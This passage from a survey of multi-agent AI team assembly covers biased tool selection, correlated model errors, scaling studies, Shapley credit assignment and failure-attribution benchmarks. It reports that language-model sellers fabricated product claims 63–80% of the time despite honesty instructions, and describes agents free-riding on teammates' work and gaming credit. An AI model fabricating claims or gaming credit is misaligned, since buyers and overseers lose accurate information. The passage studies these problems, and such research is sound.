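An assembler also uses developers' descriptions of their agents, which may be the only information it has about a new agent. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between two tools for a request. Adding phrases such as "world-class" and claims of popularity to one tool's description raised its share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. A single superlative worked about as well as a checkable technical specification.

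Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, such as a maximum file size of 5 MB for a 300 MB file, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with praise. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the right region or language, with or without praise. The errors were most common when the limit used a different unit from the request or fell only slightly short.

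Order had a larger effect than praise. When two tools had identical descriptions, models chose the first-listed tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. In a separate exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second-listed tool more often. Wang's main results cover tools and small models, so the effect may differ when stronger models choose agents.

Even without praise or false claims, an agent's description can decide whether it is chosen, so a developer could win more work by rewriting one sentence. *Not Birds of a Feather* had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a partner from six agents that differed only in personality, after telling it that they were equally capable. For creative tasks, it always chose the agent described as open to new ideas, and for planning tasks it chose the conscientious one 97% of the time. It never chose the agreeable one in the 375 trials.

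Registries can reduce the effect of praise by listing capabilities and limits in separate fields. In Wang's tests with numerical limits, using separate fields and removing the praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Randomising the list order would stop any developer from gaining a lasting advantage from its position. Neither change helps if a developer enters a false limit, but a short trial before hiring could expose it.

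Asking agents to describe themselves honestly is not enough. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings in a competitive market. The models had instructions to be honest, yet their fabrication rates were between 63% and 80%. The researchers propose lowering a seller's rating according to its complaint rate D:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

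Here r is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, c sets the overall severity, and τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%. An honest seller then loses nothing, while a seller with complaints from 17.5% of buyers is penalized for the excess of 10 percentage points. The factor with λ makes penalties heavier for highly rated sellers, because buyers check these sellers' claims less carefully and so complain less often about false ones. At the recommended λ of 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess as a seller with a rating of zero.

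In the simulation, the penalty protected buyers without harming honest sellers. It reduced the models' fabrications when each drop in their rating was followed by a reminder to watch their reputation and sales. The platform uses the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints, so the method needs enough honest sellers. It also needs buyers who notice false claims.

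## Why members' ratings do not predict the team's quality

An assembler that picked the highest-rated agents could still build a poor team, even if every rating were accurate. A team's result also depends on which tasks each member fails and how the members work together, and individual ratings don't measure either of these.

### A vote among three agents

The simplest kind of team answers by majority vote. Suppose three agents are each right on 80% of questions but fail on the same ones. Whenever one is wrong, all three are wrong, so the vote is also right 80% of the time. Three other agents are each right on only 75% of questions, but their failures are independent. Their vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

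0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844, or 84.4%

An assembler that ranks agents by individual score would pick the three 80% agents and get the worse team. Individual scores don't measure the interaction effect, the part of a team's result that depends on who works with whom.

This effect can be much larger. If three agents each fail on a different third of the questions, each scores only 67%, but on any given question two of the three are right, so a majority vote is always correct.

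Checking how often pairs of agents fail together isn't enough to predict a team's quality. In both teams below, each agent is right on half of the questions, and any two agents fail together on a quarter of them. The questions fall into four groups of equal size.

| Agents that fail in each of the four groups | Majority vote is right | At least one agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| None; A and B; A and C; B and C | 25% | 100% |
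| A; B; C; all three | 75% | 75% |

The second team's vote is right three times as often. But a router that always picked the right agent for each question would do better with the first team, so the best choice of members depends on how the assembler will combine them. Chen (2026) proves more generally, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once.

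### Models share their mistakes

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice exam. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, models that all give the correct answer appear to share an error.

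Shared wrong answers are especially harmful to a vote. If two of five agents are right, the right answer wins when the other three each give a different wrong answer, but loses when all three give the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

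A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If ρ is the average correlation between two votes, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models had about 2.2 effective votes, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.39. The number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so even a hundred such models would have fewer than 2.6. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best judge. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or inferring the judges' reliability statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

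Such figures need careful interpretation because models also agree when they are right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' votes were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. The estimate compares how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages with how much it would vary by chance. By that method, five perfect models would count as a single vote because they would always agree.

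Chen measured shared failure more directly, by counting the questions that every model got wrong. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, so no vote or router could exceed 94.8% with that pool. The best single model scored 83.6%. A team could improve on that, but only if it could identify which model to trust on each problem. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen trained several routers to do this, and the best router scored only half a percentage point higher than the best model.

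The format of a test can hide failures that all the models share. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the correct answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same 10 questions. Some of the earlier correct answers may have been guesses, which would be little help to a customer who needs a written analysis.

Chen's ceiling applies only when the team's final answer is one that a member produced working alone. A team can exceed it by combining partial answers. In an example from Sakana AI, Gemini and GPT-5.5 each made a different mistake on a question about a computer game. A second instance of Gemini identified what was right in each answer and produced a correct answer.

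Choosing members only because they disagree does not solve the problem either. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) warns that accurate models tend to agree and fail together, so selecting for disagreement may favor weaker models. *BioEVAL* (2026) tested every possible voting team of three, five and seven models on 359 bioengineering questions. Teams of the top models did only modestly better than the best single model. The weakest models had more distinctive patterns of success, but they were wrong too often to help much.

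An assembler that stores each agent's result on every question, instead of only a total, can calculate any team's vote without running the agents again. It would have to test the winning team on new questions, because the highest score among many teams will be partly due to luck. It also can't calculate from these records how the agents would perform if they talked to one another or divided the work.

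### When adding agents helped and when it hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of such teams. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an architecture (a way of organizing the agents). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

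The five architectures were a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directed three agents and checked their work. In a decentralized team, three agents debated. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, and its agents also messaged each other directly. All architectures had the same tools, instructions and limit on total working steps, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team.

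| Benchmark | Success of a single agent | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralized |
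| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all benchmarks and team architectures was −0.3%.

The two extremes differ in how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings and assessed operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered less. In a typical PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team gave the crafting to one agent and added two unnecessary ones, one to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. *Language Model Teams as Distributed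 Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in other research, where teams did better on tasks that divide into parallel parts and worse on tasks whose steps depend closely on one another.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Strong agents leave less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. In 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help, although each case had only 20 tasks. WorkBench is an exception, because decentralized teams gained there even though single agents already succeeded on 63% of tasks.

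The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. The term for the threshold in the researchers' equation has a p-value of 0.004 in a simple analysis, but 0.105 when the analysis accounts for similarities among results on the same benchmark. The paper calls this saturation its most robust finding, but the term that passes the stricter test mainly measures how hard a task is for a single agent. Because the study used only six benchmarks, the 45% threshold is a reason to test a team carefully rather than a fixed limit.

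Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, whose orchestrator could catch mistakes before merging the results. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' activity. When the researchers compared the number of failed tasks instead, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The independent teams also didn't vote, so their poor results provide little evidence about majority voting.

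### What the equation can predict

The researchers' equation predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measurements of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained about 36% (R² = 0.360). The detailed measurements of coordination therefore added little to the prediction.

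The equation was much better at choosing an architecture than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based only on model ability. Poor score predictions can still rank the options correctly if the errors raise or lower all the scores together. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the 87% does not show that the equation can choose well for a new kind of work.

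It also did badly when Kim, Gu and colleagues tested it on the web research tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid architecture would be best for all three and was wrong each time.

Most importantly for an assembler, each team in the main experiment used one model for all its members, so the results can help choose how to organize a team but not which models to put in it. A smaller experiment on web research mixed models, and the results depended heavily on their roles. When Gemini 2.5 Pro directed agents running on GPT-5, the team scored 17%, 20 points below a centralized team made up only of the stronger model. In debates, adding one GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, to two GPT-5 agents raised the score from 50% to 56%. With about 100 tasks, that gain could be luck, but the 20-point loss is harder to explain that way.

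### How teams lose what their members know

Agents lose information when they pass messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If X is the material an agent has read, M the message it writes from that material and Y the correct answer, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

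A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes, so a single agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly has at least as much information as one that reads only other agents' summaries. Real models don't use long texts perfectly, so a good summary may help a model notice an important detail it would otherwise overlook. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in such cases.

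When each agent has different evidence, sharing it through messages can be essential, but agents may fail to do so. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave five agents a choice among four candidates. The evidence they all saw favored a wrong candidate, while the evidence divided among them favored the right one. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. The five agents debating were right only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and stronger models may share evidence better.

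Coordination also uses up a team's budget. In the scaling study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The study reports an average reasoning budget of 4,800 tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. If spread evenly, that is about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent, 170 for a centralized team and 110 for a hybrid team. The number of pairs that could talk to each other also grows faster than the team, from 3 pairs among three agents to 28 among eight.

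In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents on software projects from 1 to 32. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. The experiment measured only token use, so a team of eight may not produce the best software.

Errors can pass from one member to the next. If a searcher, an analyst and a writer each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and nobody catches an earlier mistake, the finished study will be free of errors only 86% of the time (0.95³). *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that one invented fact or wrong tool call can spread through successive rounds and make it hard to tell where the failure began. A writer who spots a misread table can stop that error from spreading, so the ability to check others'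 work may matter more in a team than an individual writing test would suggest.

Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of debate, a the chance that the round corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes the change in p as

change = (1 − p)a − pb

Debate leaves accuracy unchanged when p = a / (a + b), where p is the share of answers that are right beforehand, a is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and b is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a is 20% and b is 10%, accuracy stays the same at 67%. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. The same debate therefore helps weak agents and harms strong ones, even though it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones.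 The formula assumes that a and b don't depend on how many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

### Teams that fall short of their best member

A strong agent can lose a vote to weaker ones. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right only 88.9% of the time, about six points less than the strong agent alone. With the best weights for their accuracies, the strong agent would always outvote the other two. The team would then be right 95% of the time, and running the other two agents would cost money without improving accuracy.

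Chen found this pattern in real models. Fifteen models form 455 different teams of three. On average, a team's majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the team's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier mix of questions.

Agents that talk to each other can also fail to follow the expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell short of their expert's performance by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when they were told which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', and larger teams did worse. Compromising also made teams more robust to adversarial input, because no single member could easily control the answer. Training agents to defer to experts could therefore make teams more accurate but also more vulnerable to an agent with a false rating.

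Mixing models works better when they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among different models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the best one. With three answers on each side, the mixed team scored 2.7 points higher on average, and it led by 1 to 5 points in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

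### Does a team beat one model with the same computing budget?

A team of five agents that debates for three rounds produces 15 answers. If the team beats a single answer from one model, the cause may be the debate or the extra attempts. It is fairer to have the single model answer several times and compare its most common answer with the team's.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the difference with results from Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The debate was more accurate than a single answer, but the agents had already produced five answers before it began, and a vote on those would have been more accurate still and used less computation.

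Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies, including the one by Choi and colleagues, and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote or similar combination of repeated answers. In 53 of the 123, the team did not beat this stronger baseline. In most of those 53, the team's lead over the single answer had been small enough to be luck. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. The deficit was only 1.2 points where the studies had matched a specific resource.

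The audit can't show how often teams fail in general, because six of its nine studies were skeptical investigations. It also used only 18 comparisons from the scaling study, all on software repair and command-line work, and left out the financial tasks, where teams gained the most.

Direct experiments also give some support to single agents. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B on a broad exam. A debate scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debate used 40% more tokens. Both tests used questions that one agent could read in full, so dividing the work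 had little room to help.

The strongest evidence for teams under a controlled budget is the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, but even there the budgets were not fully equal. Across the scaling study as a whole, centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have processed about three times as many tokens in total. Newer models also did better in teams. On web research, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best team, while GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Each team score is the best of four, so luck probably inflates both gains and may account for all of GPT-5.2's.

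Sakana AI reports gains with stronger models. Its system Fugu-Ultra, which writes a plan for several models, scored 82.1% on Terminal-Bench, while the best model in its pool scored 78.2%. On LiveCodeBench it led by 4.7 points. But Sakana AI did not give the single models an equal token budget. Fugu-Ultra's plans could have up to five steps, each with unlimited interaction with the task environment. For LiveCodeBench, Sakana AI also fixed a bug in its own test software that had rejected valid programs, and took the single models' scores from another tester.

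Sakana AI made some of its comparisons under more equal conditions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder programming test, the company ran the single models itself, and Fugu-Ultra led GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points. In another test, each system wrote a program to work out the reading order of scattered characters in classical Japanese letters, then improved it using the same search procedure. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model 0.642, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's reading. These results make it more likely that the team itself helped, but Sakana AI did not test whether a single model with several attempts and the same total budget would have done as well.

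The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly test different kinds of work. When every agent sees the same question and nothing outside the team can check the answer, repeated attempts by one strong model are usually at least as good as a discussion. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis, discussion could still help when agents hold different evidence, when a reliable external check accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones, or when different models make different mistakes. In the heat-pump study, separate agents could reasonably search for suppliers in different countries, and a program could check that their sales figures add up. The five-year forecast depends on all of those figures, so one agent with the complete tables may do it better than a team, even if every member of the team has a higher rating.

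## How credit and blame are divided within a team

An assembler that learns from experience gets one result for the whole team but keeps a separate score for each agent, so it must divide each success or failure among the members. This problem is called credit assignment. The division influences which agents get the next job, and two sensible rules for dividing credit can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

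### One team under three rules

Suppose an assembler has tested agents A, B and C alone and in every combination. A and B have similar skills. C does badly alone but has a skill that the other two lack.

| Members | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60% | 60% | 30% | 62% | 80% | 80% | 82% |

The simplest rule is to credit each agent with its solo score, which ranks C last. But A and B together complete only 62% of tasks, and replacing either of them with C raises this to 80%.

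The leave-one-out rule removes one member at a time and measures the loss. Without A, the full team drops from 82% to 80%, so A gets 2 points. B also gets 2, and C ranks first with 20. But the low scores for A and B are misleading too, because the team can do without either one only while it has the other. If an assembler dropped both, the team would lose 52 points, not the 4 that their scores add up to.

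The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average of what an agent adds to the team, taken across every order in which the members could have joined. Three agents can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 2 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 50 | 30 |
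| Average (Shapley value) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 23.3 |

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using this rule to train teams of language models. If v(S) is the success of a group S, and n is the number of agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all groups S that do not contain i

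The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For A, S can be empty, B alone, C alone, or both B and C, so the sum is 60/3 + 2/6 + 50/6 + 2/3 = 29.3.

Shapley values add up to the team's result, which is 82 points in the example. They give equal credit to agents that contribute equally and none to an agent that never changes the result. Solo scores add up to 150 and leave-one-out scores to 24, so neither rule divides the team's 82 points.

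A fair division of credit can still be a poor guide to choosing agents. If the assembler could keep only two of the three agents and chose those with the highest Shapley values, it would keep A and B, which together complete 62% of tasks. If it used leave-one-out scores instead, it would keep C and either A or B, and that pair would complete 80%. The Shapley value includes what A and B would have added to teams that the assembler will not use.

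### What it takes to calculate a Shapley value

Three agents form seven possible groups, six form 63 and twenty form more than a million. At 100 tasks per group, calculating credit exactly for six agents takes 6,300 runs. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by averaging over a sample of the orders in which agents can join the group.

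Even the exact calculation gives uncertain values, because each success rate comes from a limited number of tasks. In the example, A leads C by 6 points. If each group had attempted a separate set of 100 tasks, this lead would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so C could still deserve more credit than A.

The values also depend on the judge grading every group by the same standard. If C alone had completed 30% of tasks but a lenient judge had reported more than 42%, C would have ranked first. An assembler that uses a language model as its judge can make this error even when no agent has changed.

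Evaluators also have to decide what happens when an agent is missing, and their choice can greatly affect how much credit that agent gets. Yang and colleagues replay the recorded conversation up to the missing agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing one either does nothing or is replaced by a standard model. In the heat-pump study, the writer would seem indispensable if there would be no report without it, but it might earn little credit if a standard model could write nearly as well.

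Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that reruns are expensive and unstable, because removing one agent changes what all later agents read and write. They instead analyze a single run. A language model traces each point that earned marks in the final answer back to the agents whose statements supported it. If a point needed evidence from B and a conclusion from E, the two share the credit equally. An agent that merely reworded B's evidence gets no credit if E could have used the original.

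On medical questions with a team of three agents, this method needed one call to the models instead of the seven needed for the full Shapley calculation. Its rankings largely agreed with those from the full calculation (rank correlation 0.81). In other workflows, some agents that contributed little could still do great damage when they failed. For example, a checker that finds no errors may add nothing to the report, but removing it could be a serious mistake.

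### Credit without contribution

Many learning methods give every member the same reward for a team's success, so an agent can earn credit without doing anything useful. Suppose agent D joins A and C and only repeats what they say. The team still completes 80% of its tasks. If the assembler records that figure for each member, D gets a better record than A earned alone and is assigned more work. Ratings by teammates, which DyLAN uses, may not help if agents rate a teammate highly for repeating their answers.

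Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values both give D zero. Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley values also discourage duplication, because an agent that repeats another's work receives almost no credit for it. This is true of an agent like D, which has nothing to copy when it works alone, but not of an agent that can do the same work independently. For example, B adds only 2 points once A is on the team, yet its Shapley value is 29.3.

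A developer in an open marketplace could exploit this by adding copies of an agent. With only A and C on the team, A's Shapley value is 55. If A's developer added an exact copy of A, the two copies would together receive 56.7 points, even though the team would do no better. The gain is small here, but the customer might also have to pay for a third agent.

Agent-level credit also hides wasted work by useful agents. A search agent may send ten messages, only three of which help. Training that treats every step of a successful run as correct would reward the other seven too, so the agent would not learn to stop sending them.

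Yang and colleagues divide each agent's Shapley value among its messages. A language model labels a message +1 if it advanced the agent's overall contribution, 0 if it was irrelevant and −1 if it worked against that contribution. Useful messages receive more of the credit, but the agent's total stays the same. If the agent's total is negative because it harmed the team, the messages that advanced the harm receive the largest penalties.

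When a run fails, the proposed method identifies the first error. Some methods for training single agents treat every later step as wrong, which in a team would penalize an agent that tried to repair the damage. Yang and colleagues propose rewarding such attempts instead. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it does not show that the rewards would reduce free-riding. That would depend largely on whether the labelling model could tell a useful message from one that only sounds useful.

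Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, tested a simpler way to divide blame. Their system charges each role according to the share of its own steps that caused a failure:

charge = −(own steps at fault / all own steps)

A role with one faulty step out of four gets a penalty of −0.25, which the system combines with rewards for valid work and a correct answer. With a small model, training several roles together raised average accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 2.8 points for training one role. This suggests that the combined reward is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A role could also halve its penalty to −0.125 by adding four harmless steps.

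### Finding the agent and step that failed

In failure attribution, a program reads the record of a team's failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is usually the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and when. It has 184 failures. Later benchmarks were meant to be more realistic. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which adds the instructions and messages that each agent received and the means to rerun the team. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,140 failures from much longer runs, averaging 156 steps.

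| Benchmark and method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best result in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, the benchmark's own method | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The method in the second row, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), starts from the team's final answer and works backwards, following handovers between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in their messages. This leaves much less text for the language model to read. On LongRCA Bench, CoLFA found the exact step in up to 23.6% of failures, using about 22,000 tokens each. The most accurate rival with the same model found 21.8% and used nearly ten times as many tokens.

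Short runs also partly explain CoLFA's 46.2% on Who&When. CoLFA scored 32.8% on the benchmark's hand-built teams, whose runs average 52 steps. The best method on TraceElephant found the decisive step in only a third of failures, even with complete records and reruns. Both tests supplied the correct answer to the task, which an assembler usually won't have. Without it, the TraceElephant figure fell to 27.6%.

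Blame is even harder to assign when records are missing. When Chen and colleagues withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the team, accuracy fell from 30% to 17% in identifying the step at fault and from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent. An assembler that uses agents from outside developers may receive only their outputs, so its accuracy could be closer to the lower figures.

An example from LongRCA Bench shows why it is difficult to find the error that caused a failure. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. Later agents checked the budget and corrected an unrelated sum, but did not correct the hotel cost. In half of the benchmark's failures, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error, and a program had to pick out that error from the later work that relied on it.

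Naming the agent at fault looks easier partly because some roles fail more often than others. On LongRCA Bench, always blaming the role most often at fault in each kind of task would have been right 40.3% of the time. The benchmark's own method reached 51.1%, so reading the records added only about 11 points.

Mistaken blame does less harm when an assembler averages over many failures. Suppose the analyst causes 60 of 100 failures, and the searcher and the writer cause 20 each. If a program identifies the right agent 66% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other two, it will blame the analyst for about 46 failures and each of the others for about 27. The analyst still gets the most blame, but by a much smaller margin than it should.

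Averaging doesn't help if the program tends to make the same mistake. Ma and colleagues describe a typical case in which a method assigns blame to the last agent for reporting that it found nothing, when an earlier agent had made the search too narrow. An assembler that learned from such errors would keep replacing the wrong agent.

### When several agents share the blame

The usual definition assumes that correcting one step would have saved the run. Suppose the analyst in the heat-pump study misreads a sales table and the writer separately invents a forecast. Correcting either mistake leaves the other, so neither step meets the definition. Now suppose only the analyst makes a mistake, but the writer had the original table and could have noticed the misreading. Better work by either agent would have saved the study, so both steps qualify. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution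 in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual convention of blaming the earliest step in such cases.

Benchmarks disagree on this convention. LongRCA Bench assigns blame to the agent that introduced the error, even if a later check missed it. TraceElephant moves the blame to the checker if checking was that agent's job, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. If the heat-pump team had a checker who overlooked the misread table, LongRCA Bench would blame the analyst and TraceElephant would blame the checker. An assembler might reasonably replace either agent, or both.

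*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that annotators can rarely test their verdicts about which step caused a failure, because they don't know what the ideal action would have been and can't rerun the team from that point. Annotators also often disagree. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, and LongRCA Bench excludes the cases that remained unclear.

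*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts often have legitimate reasons to disagree about which step caused a failure. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code. For the study, three experts marked every step they thought led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

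In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They had each model analyze a failure several times, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On short runs by automatically built teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for random guesses. On longer runs by hand-built teams, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13. The models' rankings are clearly useful, but on the longer runs they still differ considerably from the experts'.

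Experts agree much more often on some tasks than on others. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators had to choose a single critical step. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for long programming tasks. The experts in the study by In and colleagues could mark as many steps as they liked, which gave them more room to differ. An assembler can therefore trust a single verdict more when the rules are clear and the job is simple.

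Sometimes no agent is to blame for a failure. *Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, points out that programming agents can fail because of unclear instructions, unreliable tests or a broken environment. If an assembler counts these failures as agents' errors, it will learn to avoid agents that did nothing wrong.

### Failures made to order

Researchers can avoid disputes over what caused a failure by creating the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made this way. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the inserted error made it fail, so the cause is known.

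The inserted errors can leave traces unrelated to the mistake. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs from one of the benchmark's systems. In 310 of them, the faulty step was the last one with any written reasoning from the agent. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, without using what was written. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right in 58.8% of cases.

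Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. An assembler that chose its failure detector by the original score would have picked a model that had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped.

Another benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify all the agents at fault. On one measure that gives partial credit, a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct lists, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%, so partial credit can hide how much better a model is at identifying the agents at fault than a rule that blames the whole team.

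### Random draws in Agent Arena

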